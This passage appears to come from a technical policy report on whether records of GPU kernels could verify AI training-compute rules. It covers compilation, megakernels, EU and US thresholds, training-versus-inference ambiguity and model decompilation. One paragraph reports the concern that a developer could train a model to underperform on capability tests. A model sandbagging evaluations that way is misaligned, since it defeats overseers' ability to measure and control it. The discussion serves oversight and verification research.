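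The extra search is slow. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) reports compilation times for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on an H100. PyTorch's default compilation took 6 seconds and made the model 1.20 times as fast as uncompiled PyTorch. The most thorough autotuning took 387 seconds and made it 1.32 times as fast. A developer who serves a model for months would probably accept the longer compilation, while a researcher trying out an idea might not, so the two could run the same model with different kernels.

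PyTorch 2 and Triton compile just in time, meaning that they create a kernel when the program first needs it. XLA, the compiler behind Google's JAX framework, does the same job for TPUs and other accelerators. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) shows what Triton leaves on the host after it compiles a simple addition kernel for an AMD chip. The folder contains several intermediate versions, from Triton's own representation down to assembly language, as well as the final binary. The intermediate versions are much easier to read, but the accelerator receives only the binary. (Red Hat's aim is to sign such files against corruption.)

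Just-in-time compilation also means that nobody can simply list a workload's kernels before it starts. A verifier could try to reproduce them from the source code, but would need the same compiler version, settings, array sizes and autotuning results.

### Reduced precision

Developers increasingly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers because newer chips multiply them faster than 16-bit ones. These small formats cover a narrow range, so groups of numbers share a scale factor that the hardware multiplies back in. An 8-bit copy of `W_up` takes 67 MB instead of the 134 MB a 16-bit copy takes, plus 2 MB of scale factors if every 32 weights share a one-byte factor.

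The compiled kernels keep the number format because the chip needs it to interpret the bits, but the original 16-bit values are lost because rounding has discarded part of each number. Reduced precision can also mean that a tensor in the program no longer corresponds to a single array in memory. *FLAMIA* (2026) explains why this happens when developers train attention in low precision. Each of the six main arrays is used in two multiplications, which add up numbers along different directions. The hardware requires each group of numbers that shares a scale to run in the direction of the addition, so the usual method needs two low-precision versions of each array. FLAMIA's method avoids this by sharing one scale across 32 tokens and the full width of a head.

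An observer who found two different blocks of bytes would need a way to tell whether they held two tensors or two versions of the same tensor. Conversion kernels could help, because they read the original array and write its low-precision versions.

### Splitting and replaying the work

Large models run on many chips at once. Suppose eight accelerators split the 16,384 columns of `W_up`, so that each receives 2,048 columns and performs about 137 billion operations. A record from one of them would look the same as a record from an unsplit layer with an output width of 2,048. No single chip holds the full width of the layer, so an observer would need records from all eight and from the traffic between them to work it out.

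Developers also try to reduce the number of launches. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) counts 8 to 12 launches per block. Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 blocks, needs about 283 launches per generated token, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, needs about 323.

To save time, PyTorch can record such a sequence once and replay it with a single command. Nvidia calls this feature CUDA Graphs, though the graphs record kernel launches rather than a framework's operators. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues found that a launch on an H100 took 2.1 microseconds without CUDA Graphs and 1.3 microseconds with them.

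The chip does the same work during a replay, but a monitor that logged only the host's commands would record one entry per token instead of about 283. To identify the work in each replay, it would have to keep the original recording, with its kernels, order and arguments. Trident notes that PyTorch can use replay only if the work meets certain constraints on control flow and memory layout, so the log may alternate between replays and ordinary launches.

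### One kernel for the whole model

Since 2025, some developers have gone further and merged an entire pass through a model into a single kernel, called a megakernel, again for speed. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) describes how ordinary inference software divides a pass into dozens or hundreds of kernels. The chip does no useful work while one kernel finishes and the next starts.

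Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, estimated how much speed Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 blocks, loses to stalls between kernel launches. An H100 can read the model's weights about 1,350 times a second, which sets the upper limit when it serves one user. With seven launches per block and 5 microseconds of stalling at each, the rate would drop to about 770. To avoid these stalls, they merged about a hundred kernels into one megakernel containing an interpreter, a program that works through a list of instructions. It uses seven kinds of instruction, each covering several operators. One combines normalization, the first linear layers of attention and the step that encodes each token's position.

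Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes a full server of this type for a model with 30 billion weights. The host writes a list of small tasks into the accelerator's memory. Each task is a row of 32 integers. The first integer is an opcode, which selects one of 16 kinds of operation, and others give the layer and the tile of the result to compute. The engine was 1.58 times as fast as vLLM, a standard inference program, when serving a single user.

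This design moves information from the launch record into data. A log of launches would show only one kernel per token, and that kernel could do different work if the host gave it a different task list. Someone who read the task list would learn more than from ordinary launches, because the list explicitly includes the layer number. But they would still need to know Cohere's own opcode numbering, in which, say, 3 means an attention step. The list is also incomplete, because the chip generates some of the attention and expert tasks as it runs.

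Some megakernels don't keep their structure in a list. *FlashFormer* (2025) tailors its kernel to one model's width and number of attention heads. A compiler can write such sizes into the machine code as constants, so they don't need to appear among the launch arguments.

The first megakernels took experts a lot of work, but *MPK* (2025) presents a compiler that produces them automatically and can build in the communication between chips. Still, megakernels won't replace ordinary kernels everywhere. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan, 2026) found that the best design for three models used from zero to four megakernels, depending on how many requests the chip handled at once. Cohere says separate kernels work well for training, where each one has enough work to fill the chip. Most compute thresholds concern training, so megakernels may be less of an obstacle for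 these rules than they first appear.

### Kernels written by AI models

AI models now write kernels too. *KernelBench* (2025) introduced a widely used test in which a language model receives a PyTorch program and has to write faster kernels for it. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trains models to write Triton kernels. In *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), an AI agent improved a megakernel without supervision, making it between 1.25 and 1.72 times as fast as the starting version.

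Some reported gains are much larger. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents produced a fused mixture-of-experts kernel with speedups of 38 to 240 times. Such figures depend heavily on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares against uncompiled PyTorch and acknowledges that this favors the AI models, since PyTorch's compiler would fuse many of the operators. *Dr. Kernel* also tests against compiled PyTorch and finds less room for improvement.

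For a verifier, how easy these kernels are to produce matters more than how fast they run. Writing a new kernel used to require a specialist, so a catalogue of the common ones could cover most honest developers' workloads and stay current for a while. If an agent can write kernels for each model, chip and array size, honest developers will have many that nobody else has seen. An unfamiliar kernel would then be weak evidence that a prover was hiding something.

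### How many kernels does a model use?

The number of different kernels was already large before AI models began writing them. In *Composable Architecture Primitives for the Era of Efficient Generalization*, Davies (2024) trained ten AI applications on three generations of Nvidia chips (the P100, V100 and A100) and counted the distinct kernel names. The table gives the results for five applications and for the whole collection. For GPT-3, Davies tested one layer, recreated from public code, because the full model did not fit on one chip.

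| Application | P100 | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of GPT-3 (language) | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| MuZero (playing games) | 77 | 70 | 59 |
| SwinV2-B (images) | 77 | 89 | 103 |
| WaveNet (speech) | 118 | 217 | 210 |
| QDTrack (tracking objects in video) | 240 | 272 | 251 |
| All applications, without duplicates | 603 | 736 | 744 |

The ten applications used 185 different operators, so on the A100 there were about four kernels for every operator. Much of the variety came from matrix multiplication. Nvidia's libraries implement this one operation as many separately named kernels for different array shapes, and the applications used 123 of them on the P100, 259 on the V100 and 308 on the A100.

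Language models are more uniform than the rest. In the GPT-3 layer, 15 kernels accounted for 90 percent of the running time. *TaxBreak* (2026) finds a similar pattern in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that launched 93,053 kernels to produce ten tokens. There were about 0.2 percent as many different kernel names as launches, which suggests around 200 distinct kernels. An analyst who identified a few dozen of them could probably account for most of the work. But these counts rely on kernel names, which a prover could change at will.

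Attention shows what a change of chip does to a single operator. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and the B200 to its successor, Blackwell. PyTorch's developers explain that FlashAttention-3 did not work on Blackwell because the matrix instruction it used no longer exists there. The new instruction also keeps its results in a different memory. The table compares the two kernels for one head with 8,192 tokens, using the details that Zadouri and colleagues provide. (Both chips have matrix instructions that cover far larger tiles than the 16-by-8 one in the earlier example.)

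| | FlashAttention-3 on an H100 | FlashAttention-4 on a B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix instruction | WGMMA | tcgen05 |
| Where results accumulate | Registers | Tensor memory, new in Blackwell |
| Tile of results | 64 by 128 | 128 by 128 |
| Tiles in the score matrix | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Exponentials | Dedicated unit | Dedicated unit and polynomials |
| Sizes of Q, K, V and O | 8,192 by 128 | 8,192 by 128 |
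| Operations in the two multiplications | 34 billion | 34 billion |

Only the last two rows are the same, because they follow from the mathematics, while the others follow from the hardware. Chips of the same generation can also differ. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for Blackwell consumer cards cannot make full use of Blackwell data-centre chips, which need a redesigned kernel.

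In a chatbot, each token may draw only on earlier tokens, so nearly half the score matrix is irrelevant. A good kernel skips most of that half and performs fewer than 34 billion operations, while a simple one calculates every score and then discards the unwanted ones. An observer who counts the chip's operations may therefore get different totals for two correct implementations of the same model.

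### Where profilers get their names

Engineers routinely look at charts that show which layer or operator each kernel belongs to. The tools that draw these charts, called profilers, get the names from the host, so the charts don't contradict the claim that compilation removes the names.

*Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads*, the study that timed Gemma-2B, describes how kernels are matched to the operators that launched them. While the model runs, PyTorch's profiler records on the host when each operator starts and ends, along with each call that launches a kernel. Nvidia's measurement software gives the launch call and the resulting kernel the same identification number. If the launch call took place while "linear" was running on the host, the profiler attributes the kernel to "linear". Nsight Systems, Nvidia's own profiler, does not record PyTorch's operators, so an engineer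 who uses it alone has to match kernels to operators by hand.

Kernel names can carry some of the same information. With one setting, TorchInductor produces names such as `triton_poi_fused_cat_155`, in which `poi` means the kernel processes each number separately and `cat` is the operator for joining arrays. By default, the setting is off, and the names start with `triton_` but don't describe the kernels' contents. PyTorch's developers chose this default because kernels with generic names are easier to reuse.

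The available labels also change with the software version. AMD's *Triton kernel performance model in TraceLens* lists the labels that PyTorch attaches to each kernel in a profile. PyTorch 2.4 supplied the sizes and number formats of the inputs, and PyTorch 2.11 also supplies the file that contains the kernel's source code.

All of this works because the engineer controls the host and wants accurate labels. In verification, an operator name in a profile is a statement by the prover, not an observation of the chip. The name may still be useful, since a verifier can check whether the sizes and amount of arithmetic in a kernel labelled "linear" fit that label.

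An observer with complete access to the accelerator, but no help from the host, could still establish these properties of the example block:

- The sizes of the arrays on each chip, from the launch arguments, the machine code or a megakernel's task list.
- The number formats, because the chip needs them to interpret the bits.
- The data flow between kernels, by matching the addresses that one kernel writes with those that a later kernel reads. The order of events is essential here, because compilers reuse memory and one address may hold several arrays in turn.
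- The number of operations that the chip performed, including any that a more efficient kernel would have skipped.

Compilation does not preserve these:

- The names of the model, its layers, its operators and its variables.
- The boundaries between layers, although a sequence of kernels that repeats 32 times is a strong hint that there are 32 blocks.
- The roles of the tensors. `W_up` becomes 134 MB of numbers at an address, with no label to mark them as weights.
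- Intermediate results that stay inside a fused kernel, such as the attention scores.
- The parts of the program that did not run, such as the training branch in a model compiled for inference.

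## Which terms of a rule could a perfect record of the kernels settle?

Suppose a verifier had a complete and accurate record of everything that survives compilation, listing in order every kernel run on every accelerator and every value each kernel read or wrote. Nobody could store such a record, since a single H100 can read and write terabytes of data every second, but imagining it sets aside the problems of observing a chip and trusting the observations. If this record would leave a term undecided, better monitoring of chips won't settle it.

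### Training and inference in a single layer

Many rules depend on whether a chip is training a model or running one. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the compute thresholds of the EU, an emerging British code of practice and a revoked US executive order, and found that none places obligations on inference. An operation counts towards these thresholds only if it belongs to training.

During inference, the widening layer from the transformer block multiplies its 8,192 tokens (X) by its 4,096-by-16,384 array of weights (W) to calculate Y = XW. This takes about 1.1 trillion operations. The number of operations for any linear layer is 2 × tokens × input width × output width.

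Training starts with the same step. The software then measures the error in the model's final output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much the error would change if each number were slightly larger. These rates of change are called gradients. When the calculation reaches this layer, it has already produced dY, the gradient for Y, and the layer needs two more products:

- The input gradient, dX = dY Wᵀ, which the previous layer needs in order to continue the calculation. (The ᵀ means that rows and columns change places.) Each input number affects all 16,384 outputs for its token, so its gradient is a sum over those outputs.
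- The weight gradient, dW = Xᵀ dY, which shows how to adjust the weights. Each weight acts on every token, so its gradient is a sum over the 8,192 tokens.

| Product | First array | Second array | Result | Terms in each sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward step, XW | 8,192 by 4,096 | 4,096 by 16,384 | 8,192 by 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Input gradient, dY Wᵀ | 8,192 by 16,384 | 16,384 by 4,096 | 8,192 by 4,096 | 16,384 |
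| Weight gradient, Xᵀ dY | 4,096 by 8,192 | 8,192 by 16,384 | 4,096 by 16,384 | 8,192 |

Each product involves the same three numbers in a different arrangement, so each takes the same 1.1 trillion operations. Training therefore takes about three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, or six per weight per token compared with two for inference.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the same rule of thumb for large language models, that training compute is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

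Suppose the verifier looks at just one kernel, which multiplies a 4,096-by-8,192 array by an 8,192-by-16,384 array. It could be the weight gradient in the table, or an inference step in a different model, in which 4,096 tokens pass through a layer that widens each from 8,192 numbers to 16,384. Both involve the same array sizes and the same 1.1 trillion operations, and the same compiled routine could do both jobs. The input gradient is ambiguous even within one model, because its arrays have the same sizes as those in the forward step through `W_down`, the layer that narrows each of the 8,192 tokens from 16,384 numbers back to 4,096.

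The transposed arrays don't show that the kernels are training a model, because transposition only affects the order in which memory holds the numbers, and PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights in transposed form even for inference. Gradients are usually much smaller than weights, so the values are some evidence of training, but training software often scales gradients up to suit low-precision formats.

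What happens to the result distinguishes training from inference. In training, the software subtracts a small multiple of dW from W, usually with some refinements, and the next batch of data passes through the adjusted weights. In inference, the result moves on to the activation function and the next layer, and the weights stay the same for the next request. A verifier with the whole record could therefore look for an array that multiplies one batch of data, changes by an amount calculated from that batch, and then multiplies a later batch.

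A cruder test that counted any reuse of a calculated result in a later multiplication as training would raise false alarms, because chatbots store the keys and values of earlier tokens and multiply each new query by the stored keys. But each conversation has its own keys, which the software discards when the conversation ends.

The boundary is even less obvious in some models. In linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention that requires less computation, the model keeps a single array and adds the product of a key and a value to it for every token. Over a whole text, these products sum to KᵀV, which has the same form as the weight gradient Xᵀ dY. Models with "test-time training" layers adjust a small set of weights by gradient descent while they process a prompt. The draft treaty's definition of a training run includes the phrase "optimizes an AI's parameters", which could cover such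 a model every time someone asks it a question. The perfect record would show exactly how the array changed, but the drafters would have to decide whether the array is a "parameter" in the treaty's sense.

### Clear arithmetic, unclear words

The same difficulty arises with several common techniques in which inference contributes to training.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, called rollouts, and a program or a second model scores them. The developer then trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes two operations per weight per token and involves no gradients, so a rollout taken alone is inference. But without rollouts there would be nothing to train on. Synthetic data generation is similar, but months may pass between writing the data and training on it, and the two steps may involve different models.

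Such inference can use more computation than the training it serves. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and then trains once on the best 10. For each weight and each token position, writing takes 100 × 2 = 200 operations and training takes 10 × 6 = 60. Including the writing would make the count more than four times as high.

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger parent model. If the parent is ten times as large as the student, running it takes 20 operations per student weight per token, compared with 6 for training the student. Training the parent may have taken far more operations than either. A student with a modest total could therefore get much of its ability from earlier computing, perhaps done at another company.

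Adapters raise a different problem, because most of the model never changes. The developer freezes W and trains two additional arrays, A and B, so that the layer calculates XW + XAB. If A has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 16,384 columns, together they contain 327,680 numbers, about 0.5 percent as many as W.

The computation shrinks much less. Every batch still needs the forward step through W, as well as the input gradient to train adapters in earlier layers. Only the weight gradient for W can be skipped. The thin arrays add about 16 billion operations, for a layer total of 2.2 trillion, compared with 3.3 trillion for ordinary training. A verifier who searched only for large weight gradients would miss this kind of training, although a complete record would include the adapters' smaller ones.

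In this case, it is unclear whether the developer has optimized the model's parameters or built an accessory for an unchanged model. The developer can also add AB to W afterwards, producing a single array of new weights.

### What regulators count

With a perfect record, a verifier could start from a finished model's weights, trace back every operation that influenced them, and add those operations up. The total would be a natural physical measure of training compute. The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is close to this measure. It says that providers, the companies that place models on the market, should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. But the guidelines also list exceptions, which do not follow the flow of data.

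| Computing | Could a verifier trace it back from the weights? | Must the provider count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes that update the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes, if the selection took place on the accelerators | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Yes, if the prover wrote it | No |
| Training older weights that the developer merged or started from | Yes | Yes |
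| Training a parent model for distillation | Yes | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Yes | No |
| Repeating part of the forward pass to save memory | Yes | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Usually not | No |
| Failed experiments that taught the researchers something | No | No |

The guidelines illustrate the second row with 100 generated samples, of which the developer trains on the best 10. The provider must count all 100, because the selection depended on having the full set. A data-flow record would support counting all 100 if a kernel compared their scores. If a researcher picked the samples by hand, the record would contain 90 texts with no connection to the final model. The third row also depends on whether the data is public, which the record would not show. The European Commission excludes public data because it may be impossible to distinguish from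 other public data.

A simple meter could give the wrong answer when developers repeat forward passes. Storing every intermediate result takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per weight per token, but only six count under the guidelines. For a model with 150 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, the chips would perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the legal count would be 9 × 10^24, below it. A verifier with the whole record could find the repetitions and subtract them.

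Providers may estimate compute from the model's architecture, or from the number of chips, their peak speed, their average utilisation and the duration of the run, as long as they believe the estimate is within 30 percent. A provider in this example could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith even if the true count was slightly above the threshold.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The list of exceptions and the threshold may also change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) describes the threshold as a number from 2023 that dozens of models were about to pass. He reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. A verifier who had kept only a total could apply a new threshold,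 but would need the full record to recount under a new counting rule.

American legislators wrote much shorter counting rules. California's SB 53 adds the computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, repeated forward passes, adapters or rollouts, though computing for reinforcement learning would presumably include rollouts.

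As Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, New York's original act covered any model that a developer derived from a frontier model by distillation, but the amendment removed this provision. A distilled model is now outside the definition unless its own total exceeds 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. To apply that threshold, a verifier would have had to count the new operations and establish where the initial weights came from.

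### Facts outside the computation

If a complete record goes back to a model's first random weights, a verifier can follow the model's entire history. This would settle the case in which the draft treaty allows a run that starts from fresh weights but prohibits the same run from an older model's weights. If the weights instead arrived over a network, the record would contain only their values. The verifier could compare these with copies of known models, but the copies would have to come from outside the record, as would the date the older model was created.

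*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes security hardware for AI chips that could check claims of this kind. The paper suggests that the hardware could show that nobody had ever trained a model above some threshold on a particular set of devices. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would not cover chips outside the set.

A record of all values would include the training data, since software feeds text to the chip as token numbers. A verifier who also had the list matching these numbers to word fragments, which stays on the host, could reconstruct the text and check whether it contained a given document. But China's 5 percent rule applies to each source separately, and the text may not identify its source, because two sources may supply the same paragraph. If the provider rejects a source before collecting from it, that source's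 material never reaches an accelerator. A record might also contain a virus's genome, but the tiers proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues depend on what the virus can do, which researchers learn in laboratories.

Whether two periods of training belong to the same model can even depend on who did the training. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

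Suppose a first run takes 8 × 10^24 operations and a second run continues from its weights for another 2.5 × 10^24. If one company does both, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, and the model passes the EU's threshold. If an independent company does the second run, it uses just under the limit of a third of the first run's operations, so it would not normally become a provider. If that company works on behalf of the first, the two runs are again counted together. The difference between these cases lies in a contract, so all the kernels and values could be the same in each.

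The limit of a third is quite high. By the 6 × P × D formula, ordinary fine-tuning exceeds it only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. Adapter training takes about four operations per weight per token, so it would need more than half as many. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it chose it mainly with the future in mind.

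Some duties depend on plans. California and New York count someone as a frontier developer if they have started training a model and "intend[] to use" more than 10^26 operations. A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training begins. On the first day of training, the kernel record of a future frontier model could look just like that of a small experiment.

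The breadth of a model's abilities also affects which rules apply. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that can only transcribe speech, or only forecast the weather, is outside the rules even at 10^24 operations. The American definition of a foundation model is just as hard to apply from the record. A verifier could partly judge the breadth of the training data from the reconstructed text. But whether somebody designed the model for general output depends on the designer's aim, and only tests of the finished model would show whether it can adapt to many tasks.

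Finally, the record would not identify the people who use the outputs. In both states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A customer and an outside tester could send the same prompt and receive the same answer from the same kernels, but only the customer's access would count as deployment. The text of a conversation can suggest a purpose, but a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question. New York's exemption for academic research at accredited colleges depends on who the researcher is. The New York act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

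### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more theoretical objection is that no one can reliably determine what a program does. The objection draws on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of a program's results, such as "prints the smallpox genome". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

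Suppose a perfect checker existed for programs that print the smallpox genome. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and prints the genome if and only if P finishes. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish, so the checker can't exist. The same argument, with a training run in place of printing the genome, shows that no checker can read arbitrary code and always determine correctly whether it will ever start to train a model.

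The theorem concerns a method that must handle every program and always give the right answer. A practical checker can reject code it does not understand, and developers can write in a restricted style that makes the answer easy to find. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers it unclear how relevant the theorem is to accelerators, which mostly apply simple mathematical operations to large arrays.

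They also suggest avoiding the problem by logging the operations that the chip actually performs. A program is hard to analyse because of all the paths it might take, including loops that might never end, and nobody can predict whether an arbitrary program will finish. A log is finite and contains only the path that the program took, so adding up its operations or tracing the ancestors of an array may be slow but always ends.

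This answer is convincing for rules about what has already happened, and the perfect record is a log of that sort. It also works for some rules about the future. To enforce a cap of 10^24 operations, a device does not have to predict how long the training will last, because it can keep a running total and stop the chip when the total reaches the cap. (Petrie and Aarne describe how many accelerators could keep such a total together.)

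A perfect record of the kernels could not settle terms about what a model could do. The record shows the model's answers to prompts that people have sent, whereas "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 includes help the model might give to somebody who hasn't asked yet. Testers can try only a small sample of the possible prompts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^9,623 different prompts of 2,048 tokens. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, since a model with limits on the length of its prompts and answers always finishes, so one could in principle try every prompt.

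The perfect record would help with that testing because it includes the weights. A verifier could run the model on new prompts and be sure of testing the right one. Petrie and colleagues propose hardware that would prove a model's score on an agreed test without revealing the model. But they warn that a developer might train a model to do badly on such tests, and they describe making evaluations robust against this as a very difficult open problem. Searching the training record might reveal the deception, but this would be hard to do without exposing the developer's methods. Petrie and colleagues also doubt that anyone could list all the worrying capabilities in advance.

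### Where each term can be settled

The table sorts the terms by the least evidence that would settle them, assuming that the record is perfect.

| Term in a rule | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Integer or floating-point operation | One kernel | None |
| Operations that a chip performed | One kernel at a time, added up | None, though the legal count may be lower |
| Optimizing an AI's parameters | Whole data flow | Adapters, and arrays that change during a prompt |
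| Continuing from an older model's weights | Whole data flow | Outside facts, if the record starts too late |
| Training on a particular document | Whole data flow | Needs the list of tokens from the host |
| Compute used to train one model | Mostly the whole data flow | Outside facts about public data, human choices and who did the work |
| Source of the training data | Outside facts | The same text may have several sources |
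| One model or two | Outside facts | Depends on who made the changes, and for whom |
| Broad, general and adaptable model | Outside facts | Needs judgement about the data and the design, and tests |
| Dangerous capability | Outside facts | Tests cover only a sample of prompts |
| Intention to pass a threshold | Outside facts | Plans can change |
| Deployment to a third party | Outside facts | Depends on the recipient and the primary purpose |
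| Purpose of use | Outside facts | The same conversation can serve different purposes |

Legislators can change what a verifier needs by rewriting a definition. New York's original act applied the 10^26 threshold only to models whose training compute had cost more than $100 million. A record of the kernels would not include prices, so a verifier would have needed invoices or market data as well as a count of operations. The amendment removed the cost condition, as Cooley notes, so a verifier no longer needs that evidence.

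California's yearly review of its definitions could lead to similar changes, but the goals of the review can conflict. The Department of Technology must consider both whether a definition can be verified externally and whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them. If a definition is based on planned compute, developers can tell in advance, but a verifier can confirm the amount from the kernels only after the chips have run them.

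## How much about a model has been recovered from compiled code and physical signals?

Nobody has the perfect record imagined above, so researchers have worked from partial evidence. Some have read compiled code, which contains a lot of information but is hard to obtain from an unwilling prover. Others have measured physical effects, such as the current a chip draws, which anyone with access to the power cable can record.

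### Working down from the source or up from the kernels

Baker and colleagues discuss the code problem as part of a plan for devices that would tap accelerator traffic and log random samples of everything that enters or leaves each chip, including kernels. The verifier would then have to establish that the cluster ran only the program the prover declared. Baker and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem" and sketch two ways it might be solved.

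On the top-down route, the verifier starts from the declared source code, works out which kernels and data that code should produce, and checks them against the log. This may require a compiler that both parties trust. For the widening layer of the transformer block, the verifier would expect a kernel that multiplies an 8,192-by-4,096 array by a 4,096-by-16,384 array, probably with `silu` fused onto the end. On the bottom-up route, the verifier starts from the logged kernel, finds that it multiplies two arrays and then computes x / (1 + e^(−x)), and concludes that the program contained a linear layer followed by `silu`.

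The top-down route is hard because the same source can produce different kernels, depending on compiler settings and autotuning. The bottom-up route avoids that problem but has to handle any kernel someone might write.

Both routes also require the verifier to know what each machine instruction does, but Nvidia keeps its instruction set proprietary. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running a random sample of the logged kernels on chips that both parties have secured. If the results match the log, the verifier has probably understood the instructions correctly.

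### From machine code to a typed program

Researchers have made good progress at the lowest levels. Nvidia supplies tools that turn machine code into SASS, a readable list of instructions. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with 𝔽₂ Linear Algebra* (2026) presents F2Asm, which turns SASS back into machine code. It learns the rules for encoding instructions, and it exactly rebuilt 3.41 billion bytes of machine code for Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips. F2Asm is meant to help engineers speed up kernels, but it also shows that outsiders can learn the encoding of recent chips very precisely.

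A list of instructions is still hard to analyse, partly because it doesn't show what kind of number each register holds. The same 32 bits can mean 1.0 as a floating-point number or 1,065,353,216 as an integer. Ordinary processors keep the two kinds in separate registers, which gives an analyst a clue, but Nvidia's chips use one set of registers for both.

*CuLifter* (Zhao, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recovers the missing types. It starts with instructions that allow only one interpretation, such as the addition of two fractions, and then follows the values through copies and other ambiguous instructions. Compilers sometimes save time by having one instruction produce a fraction and the next treat the same bits as an integer. CuLifter found more than 1.5 million of these points and marks each with an explicit conversion.

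The output is in LLVM IR, an intermediate language that many compilers share, so Zhao and colleagues could compile it for an ordinary processor and run it. They converted 11,977 kernels into valid LLVM code, including 4,137 from Nvidia's cuBLAS library and 63 versions of FlashAttention. They could compare the results with those from an accelerator for 3,584 kernels, and 3,452 (96.3 percent) matched. The other 8,393 remain untested because they had no observable output or because the original kernel crashed on made-up inputs.

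All 229 test programs ran correctly with type recovery, but only 13 percent did without it. The whole set of kernels took less than five hours on a single processor core, so the few hundred distinct kernels of a typical language model would be manageable.

CuLifter reaches the kernel rung of the ladder. A reader can follow the loops and arithmetic in its output, but still has to work out that a particular loop is a softmax. The study addresses the weak semantic gap, because its kernels came from Nvidia and public projects and nobody had written them to mislead. Its testing method could also help against a dishonest prover, because a verifier can run the converted kernel next to the original and check the conversion without trusting the kernel's author, at least for the inputs tried.

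### Decompiling whole models

Other researchers have recovered complete models, but from code for ordinary processors. Phones and other small devices often run a neural network as a standalone program produced by a compiler such as TVM or GLOW. The compiler turns each operator, or each group of fused operators, into a function. Security researchers wanted to know whether a thief could decompile such a program, turning it back into the original model.

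DnD (2022) was an early decompiler for several types of processor. It relied on symbolic execution, which traces formulas, rather than numbers, through the code. This method is slow, and DnD's developers tested only three small models. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) introduced BTD, which handles only code for x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers. BTD recovers the operator types, the connections between operators, the array dimensions and the weights. Its developers could recompile the recovered models.

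Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, re-examined BTD before building a successor. BTD uses machine learning to identify operators, and they found that 57.9 percent of its training data for TVM also appeared in its test data. After they removed the overlap and retrained BTD, it correctly identified 55 to 70 percent of operators in TVM's optimized code, depending on the compiler version. For one image model, EfficientNet, it identified about 5 percent with two of the three versions. BTD could still recover the models accurately after someone corrected the misidentified operators, but this took a lot of extra time.

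NeuroDeX works in four steps:

1. A general decompiler, Ghidra, turns each function into code resembling the programming language C. For TVM programs, NeuroDeX also reads the array dimensions from size checks that the compiler leaves in the machine code.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the code and names the operator. The dimensions narrow the choice. For example, a function that turns a 1-by-1,000-by-1-by-1 array into a 1-by-1,000 array must be a flattening step.
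3. NeuroDeX runs the program on an arbitrary input and watches the memory, which reveals where the weights are and which functions use each other's results.
4. It rebuilds the model in PyTorch and compares its outputs with those of the original program.

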